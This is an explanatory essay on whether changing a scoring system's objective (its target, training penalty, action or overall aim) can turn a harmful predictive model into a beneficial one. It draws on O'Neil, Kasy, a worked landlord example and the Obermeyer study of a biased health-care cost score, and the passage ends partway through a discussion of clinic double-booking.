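# Can changing the objective of a scoring system make a harmful model beneficial?

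## What does it mean to change a scoring system's objective?

In *Weapons of math destruction* (2016), the mathematician Cathy O’Neil argued that an organisation can generally make a harmful scoring system beneficial by changing its objective. With most such systems, she wrote, "the heart of the problem is almost always the objective", and a model can do good if it is changed to help people rather than exploit them. The title is her name for models that are opaque, work on a large scale and damage the people they score. Her claim comes in the last sentence before the book's conclusion, as the machine-learning consultant Eric Siegel noted in a review, *Disarming ‘Weapons of Math Destruction’* (INFORMS, 2017).

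A scoring system uses what an organisation knows about a person to produce a number, usually an estimate of how likely an event is, such as a missed loan payment, a new arrest or a hospital stay. The organisation then treats people with high scores differently from people with low ones. Lenders commonly score borrowers this way. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) lists other uses, including hiring, pretrial detention, child-maltreatment screening and welfare eligibility. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that over 60 percent of Americans live in places where judges consult such scores before trial.

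"Objective" can refer to several parts of a scoring system, so two people who disagree about O'Neil's claim may have different changes in mind.

### From records to outcomes

The chain starts with an organisation's records of people it dealt with in the past. For each person, the records may include some features (age, income, payment history), the decision staff made, and what happened afterwards. Liu and colleagues write these as X, D and Y. Most of these records exist for administrative reasons. Hospitals, for instance, collect much of their data to bill insurers.

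Someone then has to pick the target, or label: the recorded outcome that the model will learn to predict. Often nobody has written down the thing the organisation cares about. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, takes the case of a company that wants software to find good employees. Is a good employee the one who sells the most, or the one who is never late? Either answer is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing one cares about, and the choice affects who gets the job. If poorer applicants live further from the office and depend on unreliable transport, "rarely late" counts against them however well they work. (O'Neil uses "proxy" more widely, to include inputs such as a zip code that stands in for a person's reliability.)

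Training means searching for the formula that would have predicted the past targets best. A loss function puts a number on each error, and the training algorithm looks for the score r that makes the average loss over the n past records as small as possible. With squared error as the loss, the task is to

minimise (1/n) × Σ (r(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ stands for the features of person i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened to that person and 0 if it did not. The textbook name for this procedure, in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), and elsewhere, is empirical risk minimisation. The quantity to minimise is the objective in the narrow sense, the objective function. For a whole population, the best possible score under squared error is simply the share of people with features x to whom the event happens, as *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning,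 explains. Real records are finite, so a model can only approximate that share. The formula contains no term for what the organisation will do with the score, and what the organisation cares about enters it only so far as y captures it.

To act on a score, the organisation needs a threshold above which it intervenes. Sometimes capacity sets the threshold, as when a clinic with 100 places enrols the 100 patients with the highest scores. Otherwise, the organisation can base it on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose a needless intervention causes a loss of a, a missed case causes a loss of b, and correct decisions cause no loss. For a person whose probability of the event is p, the expected loss is (1 − p)a from intervening and pb from not intervening, so intervening is better when p exceeds a/(a + b). This threshold is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, 0.9 if a needless intervention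 is nine times as bad as a missed case, and 0.1 if a missed case is nine times as bad as a needless intervention.

Choosing an action is a separate step that follows the prediction. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023) point out in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* that different departments, or even different companies, often handle the two steps. A bank deciding on a loan considers the probability of repayment, but also the interest rate and its own business strategy.

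An action taken in response to a score may change the outcome that follows. *Against Predictive Optimization*, a critique of decisions based on predictions, gives the example of a judge who sets higher bail because a score predicts reoffending, which can make reoffending more likely. That outcome may then enter the records used to train the next model.

### A worked example

A hypothetical landlord has 1,000 tenants, 80 of whom will fall into arrears (owe overdue rent) over the next year. The landlord trains a score on past tenants, with arrears as the target, and sets the threshold so that the score flags 100 current tenants. Of those 100, 40 will fall into arrears and 60 will not. The other 900 include 40 who will fall into arrears and 860 who will not.

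| | Will fall into arrears | Will pay on time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The 60 flagged tenants who will pay on time (100 − 40) are false positives. The 40 unflagged tenants who will fall into arrears (80 − 40) are false negatives. The score is informative, since 40 percent of flagged tenants will fall into arrears, compared with 8 percent of all tenants. But it misses half of the tenants who will fall into arrears, and most of its flags are wrong.

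Overall accuracy is a poor guide here. The score classifies 900 of the 1,000 tenants correctly, but a rule that flagged nobody would get 920 right. The labels can also be confusing. "Positive" means the bad event in this example, but in hiring it usually means the good one, so a false negative there is a suitable applicant whom the employer turns away. *Classification* lists this reversal as a frequent source of misunderstanding.

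### Four changes under one name

The landlord might decide that its real concern is hardship and that arrears are only a proxy for it. Some tenants pay on time by skipping meals, and others fall behind because a bank transfer failed. If hardship becomes the target, the columns of the table change even before the model does. Suppose that 15 of the 60 false positives were paying their rent with borrowed money. Under the new target, they count as true positives. The landlord then has to retrain the model, because the old one learned which features go with arrears. The new model will probably flag a different hundred people. Retraining also requires past records of hardship, which the landlord may never have kept.

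A scoring system's target often changes because data for the original target is missing, without anyone rethinking the system's purpose. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, followed a data science team at an American company that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. The company wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads. The team took quality to mean that a dealer would finance the person, but few dealers shared their decisions. The team used credit scores instead, which the company had for about a tenth of its leads, and only as rough ranges. Since a score above 500 was thought to make approval much more likely, the team tried to predict who was above 500. Throughout the project, the company's stated goal remained quality, although the target had changed from dealers' decisions to credit scores. The models did little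 better than chance for people with scores near 500, and the company halted the project.

For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care, who gave similar accounts. They swapped one target for another when the first proved too hard to predict, or merged several outcomes into one, and they weighed validity against simplicity, cost and predictive performance. One company and fifteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but they do show that a target can change while the purpose stays the same. Some tasks also have several defensible targets, and *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) examines how the choice among them affects who gets selected. Each possible target also has its own errors, which may affect some groups more than others (label bias).

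A landlord who is content with arrears as the target can still add something to the training objective. Suppose that 300 of the tenants are under 30, that 40 of these will fall into arrears, and that 36 of the 60 false positives are in this younger group. The score then wrongly flags 36 of the 260 younger tenants who will pay, or 14 percent, but only 24 of the 660 older ones, or just under 4 percent. A fairness penalty puts a price on that gap:

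minimise average prediction error + λ × (gap in false positive rates)

The weight λ sets how much accuracy the landlord will give up for a smaller gap, and setting it to zero restores the original model. A constraint similarly limits the gap by capping it. If the gap closed completely and there were still 60 false positives, about 17 would be younger tenants and 43 older ones. The model would still predict arrears, and flagged tenants would be treated the same way as before.

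Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, defends measuring an algorithm's overall value by a weighted sum of accuracy and fairness measures. Someone still has to choose the weight and the fairness measure, since many fairness measures are mathematically incompatible. Adding a penalty or constraint during training, or altering the training data beforehand, requires retraining the model. The landlord could avoid retraining by setting a higher threshold for younger tenants, which Scantamburlo and colleagues class as post-processing.

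Attaching a different action to the score requires no retraining either. The landlord may refuse to renew the leases of the 100 flagged tenants, which is a punitive use, or offer each of them a meeting with a debt adviser, which is a supportive use. Both uses have the same 60 false positives and 40 false negatives, but the errors have different consequences. Under the punitive use, 60 tenants who would have paid lose their homes, and 40 who will fall behind keep theirs. Under the supportive use, 60 tenants get an offer they may not need, and 40 who will fall behind get none. Because the consequences differ, the landlord may want to move the threshold as well. If the landlord flagged 200 tenants and so caught 60 of the 80 who will fall behind, false positives would rise to 140 and false negatives would fall to 20, without any change to the model.

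American courts already use the same prediction for more than one purpose. Judges consult predictions of whether a defendant will miss a court date when deciding on pretrial detention, and Liu and colleagues describe how the same predictions also guide supervised release. Supervised release means electronic monitoring in Cook County, Illinois, while a pilot in Queens, New York, provided counsellors and social services. O'Neil discusses this kind of repurposing in another passage quoted in the INFORMS review, where she says it is up to society whether to punish the people a model identifies or reach out to them with resources.

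Scantamburlo and colleagues argue that only the use of a prediction model can be unfair, not the model itself. That seems too strong, because a target that mismeasures some people introduces error into every use of the score. But they are right that the score does not determine what action to take. It also does not show whether the action would work, because it estimates a tenant's risk of arrears, not the treatment effect of advice (the difference that advice would make compared with no advice). A landlord who wanted to rank tenants by that difference would need a new model.

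In its widest sense, "objective" means what the organisation itself is trying to achieve. O'Neil says that every model has a definition of success, and gives the example of a model of her family's dinners. Hers balances health, convenience and variety. Her children's might require ice cream at every meal, and one built by the North Korean government might select the cheapest diet that keeps the family from starving.

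To get the most from their financial aid, some American universities predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enroll. In an example that Passi and Barocas quote, a university splits a $20,000 scholarship that would cover one poor student's tuition into four $5,000 discounts for richer students, who each pay the remaining $15,000. That brings in $60,000 a year, or $240,000 over four years. A university that wanted the most diverse intake consistent with a given graduation rate would have started with a different question. Mitchell and colleagues treat the overall goal as a choice separate from the predicted outcome and the range of available actions. They argue that someone who rejects the goal will not accept a model that advances it, whatever its fairness statistics.

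If the landlord stops trying to protect its income and instead tries to keep its tenants housed, the table stays the same, because changing the aim does not by itself retrain the model. The new aim gives the staff a reason to change the target, the training or the action, and they may change all of them or none. An action can also change when the aim does not, as when a landlord offers debt advice only because it recovers more rent than eviction does. A landlord with a new aim might even stop using the score. Mitchell and colleagues raise the possibility of replacing decisions about individuals with policies for whole communities. Here, that could mean moving the rent date to the day after payday for all 1,000 tenants.

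## Why would the objective decide whether a score harms or helps?

A score that finds people in difficulty is as useful for helping them as it is for avoiding or exploiting them, and O'Neil's argument starts from this fact. Her book describes payday lenders and for-profit colleges that look for people desperate enough to accept a bad offer. A charity or public agency would have to find many of the same people before it could help them.

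Her last chapter ends with an example about political campaigns, which score voters to decide who should receive which message. A candidate for mayor picks out voters to receive angry messages about unaffordable rents. The candidate could instead use the technology to find the voters who would gain most from affordable housing, and help them get it. She concludes that changing the objective "from leeching off people to helping them" can even turn a harmful model into "a force for good". But along with a new aim and a new action, the campaign would probably need to change what it predicts, because being angry about rent is different from benefiting from cheaper housing.

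### One questionnaire, two uses

A clearer example is the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI–R), a questionnaire that asks prisoners about their convictions, drug and alcohol use, first contact with the police, and friends' and relatives' criminal records. Each prisoner's answers are scored, and the total determines whether they are classed as high, medium or low risk. When O'Neil was writing, Rhode Island used the results only to choose prisoners for programmes meant to prevent reoffending, while judges in Idaho and Colorado used them to guide sentences.

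She objects to using the score in sentencing, since no court would let a prosecutor ask for a longer sentence because the defendant's brother has a criminal record. The objection is much weaker in Rhode Island because the brother's record, though not the prisoner's fault, may be a sign that the prisoner will need support after release. So whether using a piece of information is fair depends partly on what the organisation does with it.

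How a score is used also affects whether its prediction comes true. Like higher bail, a longer sentence can help cause the reoffending that the score predicted, which makes the prediction look correct. If a programme instead prevents someone from reoffending, the prediction looks wrong. An agency that judged its score only by accuracy could therefore conclude that the model was bad when the programme had worked.

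Changing the objective can do harm as well as good. In 2022, researchers showed that a drug-safety model becomes dangerous when its objective is reversed.

### What each mistake costs

The hypothetical landlord's score flagged 100 of 1,000 tenants. Of those, 40 were heading for arrears and 60 were not. The score missed another 40 who were heading for arrears. Suppose losing a home costs a tenant $5,000 in moving expenses and higher rent, and meeting a debt adviser takes $50 worth of a tenant's time. The advice is worth $500 on average to a tenant who would otherwise fall into arrears, and nothing to anyone else.

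| Tenants | If the landlord refuses to renew flagged leases | If the landlord offers flagged tenants advice |
|---|---|---|
| 40 flagged, heading for arrears | Lose $200,000 | Gain $18,000 |
| 60 flagged, would have paid | Lose $300,000 | Lose $3,000 |
| 40 missed, heading for arrears | No change | No change, but miss a gain of $18,000 |
| 860 others | No change | No change |

When the policy is to offer advice, most of the cost of error shifts from the 60 false positives to the 40 tenants the score missed, who don't get the scheme's benefit but are no worse off than before it. The total cost of mistakes to tenants falls from $300,000 to $21,000, although the score's accuracy hasn't changed.

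Most of that improvement comes from ending the refusals. If the advice were useless, 100 tenants would each waste an hour, but all of them would still keep their homes. The landlord could also have ended the refusals by discarding the score. Keeping the score is justified only if the advice works and the score directs it better than chance would. Inviting 100 tenants at random would reach only about eight who were heading for arrears. Those eight would gain $3,600 in total, and the other 92 would lose $4,600.

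Lowering the threshold to flag 200 tenants would raise the net gain to tenants from $15,000 to $20,000 (before paying the adviser). Inviting all 1,000 would leave tenants worse off overall, because the hours wasted by the 920 who did not need advice would outweigh the benefit to the other 80.

A landlord that counts only its own money would use the same predictions differently. If a tenant in arrears costs it $2,000 and replacing a reliable tenant costs it $500, the threshold formula a/(a + b) gives 500/2,500, so it should refuse anyone whose risk is above 20 percent. If it also counted the $5,000 that a refused tenant loses, it would refuse nobody, because even when arrears were certain, a refusal would save $2,000 and cost the tenant $5,000.

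### When missing someone is the worst error

In *A good use of big data*, O'Neil (2016) describes how Georgia State University uses an algorithm to identify students in danger of dropping out. An alert carries no penalty and prompts an adviser to talk to the student, perhaps about extra tutoring or a summer class. She thinks the worst case is that some students who need help aren't offered it, which she calls "not exactly tragic". She adds that Mount St. Mary's, a college in Maryland, came close to using a similar algorithm to punish students who were badly off.

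Students and advisers at Georgia State held 51,000 meetings in a year, three or four times as many as before. Graduation rates had risen by six percentage points since 2013, and low-income and minority students had closed the gap with other students. But it is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement came from the score and how much from the extra advice. O'Neil credits the advising, which the algorithm only directed. According to NPR (2016), a Georgia State official similarly warned visitors from other colleges that the analytics would not work without the staff and resources to help students.

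Help can also do more harm than wasting an hour of the recipient's time. APM Reports (2019) found that Georgia State encouraged some students to change majors to improve their chances of graduating. That may be good advice on average, since students who drop out in debt are often worse off than if they had never enrolled. But a false alarm could lead a student who would have graduated in the original major into a different career.

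Both kinds of error are much more serious in child protection. One of O'Neil's examples of a model for the common good comes from Hillsborough County, Florida, where the nonprofit Eckerd built a model from 1,500 cases of child abuse. The warning signs included a boyfriend in the home and a parent who had spent time in foster care as a child. She says these would be unfair grounds for suspicion in a hunt for criminals, and that the model is more likely to pick out poor families, but she considers it benign if the goal is to help children. Nine children had died from abuse in the two years before the county introduced the model in 2013, and none died in the following two years. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because counties tend to adopt such tools after unusually bad years, after which deaths would probably fall anyway, and she offers no comparison with similar counties.

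Illinois later tried the same tool, Rapid Safety Feedback, and dropped it. The director of the state's child-welfare agency said it "didn’t seem to be predicting much", according to the Associated Press (2017). Gizmodo's *Illinois Scraps Child Abuse Prediction Software for Not ‘Predicting Much’* reports that caseworkers were overwhelmed by alerts about thousands of children, while the software failed to flag some who died. In *Response to Chicago Tribune story*, the developer, Eckerd Connects, defended its model and blamed errors in the data Illinois had supplied. Whoever was right, both places wanted to protect children, so the objective cannot explain why the tool seemed to succeed in one and fail in the other.

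A child-protection score is also hard to classify as punitive or supportive, because one decision can protect a child and punish a parent. When the Los Angeles Times asked O'Neil about a similar system in Los Angeles, she said someone has to weigh the abuse it might prevent against the punishment of parents who would never have harmed their child. She did not think data scientists should make that judgment. She would accept even a somewhat punitive use if people had discussed it and found it morally fair, but not a score that rose simply because a family was black or poor.

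Two cases in O'Neil's book fit her claim less well. School officials in Washington and New York wanted better teaching, and scored teachers by their students' test results. The scores were so unstable that one New York teacher got a 6 one year and a 96 the next. O'Neil wants to scrap the scores rather than find a kinder use for them, because the available data are crude proxies and teaching is too complex to model.

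The other case is St. George's Hospital Medical School in London, which built a program in the 1970s to screen applicants efficiently and without prejudice. The school taught the program to copy its staff's past decisions, which had worked against women and applicants with foreign names. A British government commission later found that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their race, ethnicity or gender. The school had a good aim but gave the program the wrong target, so her claim holds here only if "objective" includes the outcome that a model learns to predict.

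### Can a model that seeks profit do good?

In his INFORMS review, Siegel defends prediction more strongly than O'Neil does, arguing that many models do more good than bad even when their objective is profit. Companies that predict who will respond to an offer send less junk mail. Customers get better search results, film recommendations and spam filters. He also objects that O'Neil could have proposed repairing the teachers' scores instead of discarding them.

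In his examples, the company usually makes money by giving people something they want, and a mistake leaves them with little worse than a dull film or an irrelevant advert. A payday lender, however, can profit from the borrower's distress. O'Neil accepts that companies sometimes do the right thing because it is profitable. IBM began giving medical benefits to its employees' same-sex partners in 1996, when most of the companies it competed with for staff already did so. A lender whose software finds people desperate enough to pay 18 percent a month has no such reason to change.

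Siegel is right that a company need not give up profit for its model to do good. A landlord who offers debt advice only to recover more rent still helps the tenants. The effect depends on whether the organisation gains or loses when the people it scores do better. Siegel also asks whether a model does more good than harm overall, while O'Neil thinks that benefits to some people do not excuse a model that makes many others suffer. A small convenience for millions of customers might justify such a model to him but not to her.

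### Who gets to pick the objective?

O'Neil writes that society can choose between punishing people and helping them, but her own experience shows that the people who build a model may have little say in that choice. In 2013 she worked unpaid on a model to predict how long homeless families in New York City would stay in shelters, so that the city could match them with services. A colleague found that families with vouchers from Section 8, a federal housing programme, tended to leave the shelters and never return. The city had been moving families off those vouchers and onto a subsidy limited to three years. When the team presented the finding to officials, someone demanded that they take down the slide.

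Starbucks promised to put a new constraint on its scheduling software, but the old objective remained, and managers were still under pressure to keep staffing low. In 2014, after a newspaper story about its baristas' chaotic hours, the company said it would adjust the software and post all hours at least a week ahead. A year later it was still missing that target. One employee said that a manager who exceeded the labour budget could get a written warning, so it was easier to change someone's shift at short notice.

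In *The Means of Prediction*, the economist Maximilian Kasy (2025) argues that most social problems with AI lie in the choice of what to maximise, not in the algorithm that maximises it. He defines AI as automated decision-making that maximises some measurable reward, which includes most scoring systems. Computer scientists, he says, tend to assume that a harmful system has failed to maximise its reward. But a system can do harm without malfunctioning. A hiring algorithm may increase profits by ruling out applicants who are likely to have relatives to care for, and an insurer's algorithm may do so by screening out people who are likely to become chronically ill. A feed can also increase profits by promoting outrage, which critics accuse Facebook's ranking of doing.

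The landlord's table supports this argument. A perfect score would flag exactly the 80 tenants who were heading for arrears. If the landlord refused to renew their leases, no reliable tenant would lose a home, but twice as many struggling tenants would as with the imperfect score. If the landlord offered advice instead, it would reach everyone who needed it without wasting anyone else's time. Better prediction therefore helps everyone when the score is used to offer advice, but harms struggling tenants when it is used to refuse renewals.

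Kasy argues that the objective is chosen by whoever controls data, computing power, expertise and energy, which he calls the "means of prediction", after Marx's "means of production". This makes O'Neil's remedy harder, because the people who can change a harmful objective are often the ones who profit from it. Kasy argues that persuading engineers and their managers to behave better will not be enough, since both have to work within a company's need to maximise profit. O'Neil partly agrees. She proposes an ethical oath for data scientists but concedes that it would restrain only the scrupulous, and she also calls for audits and stronger laws.

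People cannot protect themselves only by keeping their own data private. Kasy (2025), in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, imagines a health insurer that learns to predict a disease from publicly available facts. Even if nobody can tell whether a given patient's records were used to train the model, the insurer can refuse coverage to anyone who fits the pattern, including people who never shared any data.

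Kasy concludes that the people a system affects should have a say in its objective. They might do this through randomly selected panels, similar to juries, or through votes they could delegate to someone they trust. Because owners are unlikely to give up control voluntarily, he looks to groups with some leverage over them, such as unions, journalists, judges and regulators. He admits that he has no detailed plan for the institutions this would require.

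Kasy's four resources fit a large technology company better than a landlord. A tenant score needs only some past records and an ordinary computer, and the landlord can refuse tenants because it owns the flats. Kasy allows for this by saying more generally that those with social power determine the objectives. But that is true of most rules and institutions, whether or not they use a model.

He also plays down the harm that a badly measured objective can do even when everyone agrees on the aim, as with a health-care algorithm that used patients' costs to decide who needed extra care. Public control would not guarantee that a score is used to support people. The elected governments of Idaho, Colorado and Rhode Island made different choices about the same questionnaire.

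## What happened when health-care scores were given a new target?

American hospitals and insurers run "care management" programmes for patients with several serious illnesses. Enrolled patients get a dedicated team of nurses and extra appointments, to catch problems before they become emergencies. Places are expensive, so many health systems use a score to help decide who is enrolled. The aim is to help people, and a high score brings an offer of help, so O'Neil's usual objection does not apply. But the maker of one of the most widely used scores had trained it to predict what patients would cost. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that this score ranked healthier White patients alongside sicker Black patients.

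The hospital could therefore keep its aim and its programme and change only the target, which makes this the clearest test of the effect of changing the target alone.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about illness

The score came from Impact Pro, a product of UnitedHealth Group's Optum division, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). At the large academic hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. Those between the 55th and 97th percentiles went onto a list for their own doctor, who decided whether they would benefit. The hospital did not consider patients below the 55th percentile.

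The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They could see the model's inputs, its target and what later happened to the patients, which is unusual for a commercial product. The model used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race, to predict total medical spending in the following year.

The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients, so an auditor who compared predicted with actual costs would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

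The picture changed when the researchers looked at illness. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients with the same score also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. If R is the score, C is the next year's cost, H is the number of active chronic conditions, and E stands for an average, then

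E[C | R, Black] ≈ E[C | R, White], but E[H | R, Black] > E[H | R, White]

Both can be true because care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance cannot explain the gap. The researchers point to other barriers, such as transport and the difficulty of leaving work or children, as well as doctors' treatment of Black patients and patients' distrust of doctors. Black patients also had lower spending on outpatient specialists and inpatient surgery, but higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis.

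Predicting cost more accurately would not have solved this problem, because even a perfect forecast would rank a Black patient below an equally sick White patient whenever the Black patient was going to receive less care.

To estimate how many places were at stake, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation relied on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be, which a model has to predict, and none of the models the researchers trained came close to 46.5 percent. News reports still often quote that figure as what a fair algorithm would achieve.

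### Three targets for the same patients

The researchers then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, using the same features and training method but a different target for each. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile in the one-third of the data that the researchers had kept out of training.

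| Target | Black share of top group | Share of all costs | Share of all avoidable costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The patients selected accounted for a smaller share of all spending (12.1 percent instead of 16.5 percent) but almost as much of the avoidable spending (18.2 percent instead of 18.7 percent). Avoidable spending matters to a hospital that wants to save money, because these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies and raise spending on primary care and help at home.

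The 14.1 percent comes from the researchers' own cost model. The hospital was using a different product, whose top group was already 17.7 percent Black. A hospital that replaced that product with the chronic-conditions model might therefore expect about 50 percent more Black patients in the top group, rather than twice as many.

Doctors' judgment did little to correct the score. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. That share would have been 18.3 percent if patients had been picked at random within each band of the score, at the doctors' enrollment rate for that band, and 26.9 percent if those with the worst predicted health in each band had been picked.

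### The maker's own test

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together, the researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target, an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent.

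This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the disparity, since nothing else in the model had changed. It also shows that a company can remove most of the bias without giving up its interest in cost. Coots, Linn and colleagues conclude only that bias from a badly chosen target can be fixed "at least in some circumstances" (*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*).

The test measured which patients a score would flag, but not whose health would improve. Neither the hospital nor the manufacturer enrolled patients under the new target and followed them. Coots and colleagues argue that people should judge an algorithm by how its decisions affect patients, and by that standard the experiment is incomplete. It relies on the assumption that the sickest patients gain most from the programme.

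The count of chronic conditions also has a weakness, because a patient has to see a doctor before anyone can record a diagnosis. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for organisations that use such scores, describes diagnoses and blood tests as much less biased than cost, but not free of bias. If Black patients' illnesses are more likely to go unrecorded, the excess of 7,758 conditions is too low, and the true gap closed by less than 84 percent.

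One organisation in the playbook wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with poorly controlled diabetes, but some patients had never had a blood-sugar test. A model trained on all patients would have treated the untested ones as if their blood sugar were normal, so the organisation trained its model only on patients with a test result and used it to predict results for the others. It planned to send home testing kits to those at highest risk. In early results, the model picked out a disproportionate number of patients of colour and people from poorer neighbourhoods.

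A new target would also not change the decisions people make after the algorithm flags a patient. *Addressing racial, ethnic and language disparities in care management* (2023), published by the Mass General Research Institute, describes a study of 23,000 patients whom an algorithm had flagged for a programme at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital system, between 2015 and 2018. After adjustment for medical and social risk, doctors had 26 percent lower odds of selecting Asian patients than White patients, and 21 percent lower odds of selecting Spanish speakers than English speakers. Among enrolled patients, the odds of getting a care plan were 50 percent lower for Asian patients and 31 percent lower for Hispanic patients.

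### Did the new target reach patients?

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues said they were working with the manufacturer, unpaid, to build a better predictor for a future version of the product. New York's insurance and health regulators demanded that UnitedHealth either show the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company publicly defended its cost model as "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to the Star Tribune. It added that the product also used more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care.

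The reply raises a fair question about what the score was for. Hospitals had begun to sign contracts that made them bear part of the cost of their patients' care, so predicting cost was useful in itself. The problem was treating the same prediction as a measure of need. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, written testimony to the US Senate, Obermeyer (2024) said that many developers sold cost predictors as measures of "health risks" or "health needs", and proposed that they not be allowed to do this.

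There seems to be no public evidence that the combined target ever went into use. In *Can AI Improve Health Without Perpetuating Bias?*, a 2023 Commonwealth Fund interview, Obermeyer said he had since worked with several other insurers and that all of their cost-predicting algorithms were biased. He thought the same fixes had worked there, but added "or what we would expect them to work", so it is unclear whether anyone had put them into practice. In Senate testimony a year later, he said that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use.

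Obermeyer said in the interview that most organisations had no list of the algorithms they used and nobody responsible for them, which may be part of the explanation. When his team suggested making a list and checking each algorithm's performance, every organisation answered that it sounded like a lot of work.

Newer audits support the diagnosis but provide little evidence about current practice. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) tests a measure of how readily a model learns from each group's records. Among high-risk patients, the measure differed by 0.47 between Black and White patients when the target was total cost, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the target was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, differences between the groups remained even with the chronic-conditions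 target. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026) looks for particular kinds of patients whose illness the care-management score estimates wrongly. It uses synthetic data, which are artificial records made to resemble real ones, so it cannot show what hospitals are using now.

Cost remains a common target elsewhere in American health care. *Machine Learning Evaluation of Racial and Ethnic Inclusion Under Alternative Cost-Based Approaches* (2026) examines a Medicare trial that let drug plans choose which patients to offer help with their medicines. Many plans adopted predictive models and criteria based on cost. Medicare also predicts patients' spending to set its payments to private insurers. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* puts that programme at more than $450 billion a year.

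The gap between spending and need varies with geography as well as race. A 2025 study of more than four million Medicare patients found that rural patients cost less and died more often than the payment model predicted, as Becker's reported in *Medicare payment tool may disadvantage rural patients*. The model is meant to set payments, not to pick patients for extra care, but anyone who used its predictions to measure need would repeat the mistake in Impact Pro.

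### Using patients' pain instead of doctors' grades

A target can be a professional's judgment instead of an amount of money. Doctors usually grade knee arthritis from an X-ray, using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale of 0 to 4. Black patients report more knee pain than White patients with the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from something inside the knee that the grade does not capture. In the Commonwealth Fund interview, Obermeyer noted that researchers had developed the grades in the 1940s and 1950s by studying English coal miners, all of them White men.

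A model trained to reproduce doctors' grades would learn to miss what the doctors miss. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Pierson, Cutler and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict from a knee X-ray how much pain the patient had reported in that knee. They used data on 4,172 people who had knee arthritis or were at high risk of it, and tested the network on people whose data were not used in training.

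The doctors' grades accounted for 9 percent of the difference in pain between Black patients and others, while the network's predictions accounted for 43 percent, or 4.7 times as much. The results were similar for patients with low incomes or less education. The network also predicted pain better than the grades did among patients overall.

Neural networks can often tell a patient's race from an X-ray, as Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*. Some of the 43 percent could therefore come from the network having learned to recognise race rather than knee damage. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because predictions also improved for patients in general, but it means the percentage does not directly measure how much hidden damage there was.

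When the researchers trained the network on less diverse groups of patients, it accounted for less of the racial gap in pain. So the gain depended on both a better target and training data that included the people whom the old grades had served badly.

If surgeons used the predictions, more Black patients might qualify for a knee replacement, because severity on the X-ray affects who is offered surgery. Pierson and colleagues did not test whether surgery would relieve these additional patients' pain. A model can identify a painful knee without revealing the cause of the pain or whether an operation would help.

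### Changing who waits

Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so many give two patients the same slot and hope that only one turns up. A score for the risk of missing an appointment helps them decide whom to double-book. Suppose a slot lasts 20 minutes. If each patient has a 90 percent chance of attending, both will turn up 81 percent of the time, and their expected total wait is about 16 minutes. If each has a 50 percent chance, both will turn up 25 percent of the time, and the expected wait falls to 5 minutes. A clinic that wants to minimise total waiting should therefore double-book the patients most likely to miss their appointments.

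Patients with a high score who do come are worse off. In the example, they wait five minutes on average, while patients with a slot to themselves do not wait.

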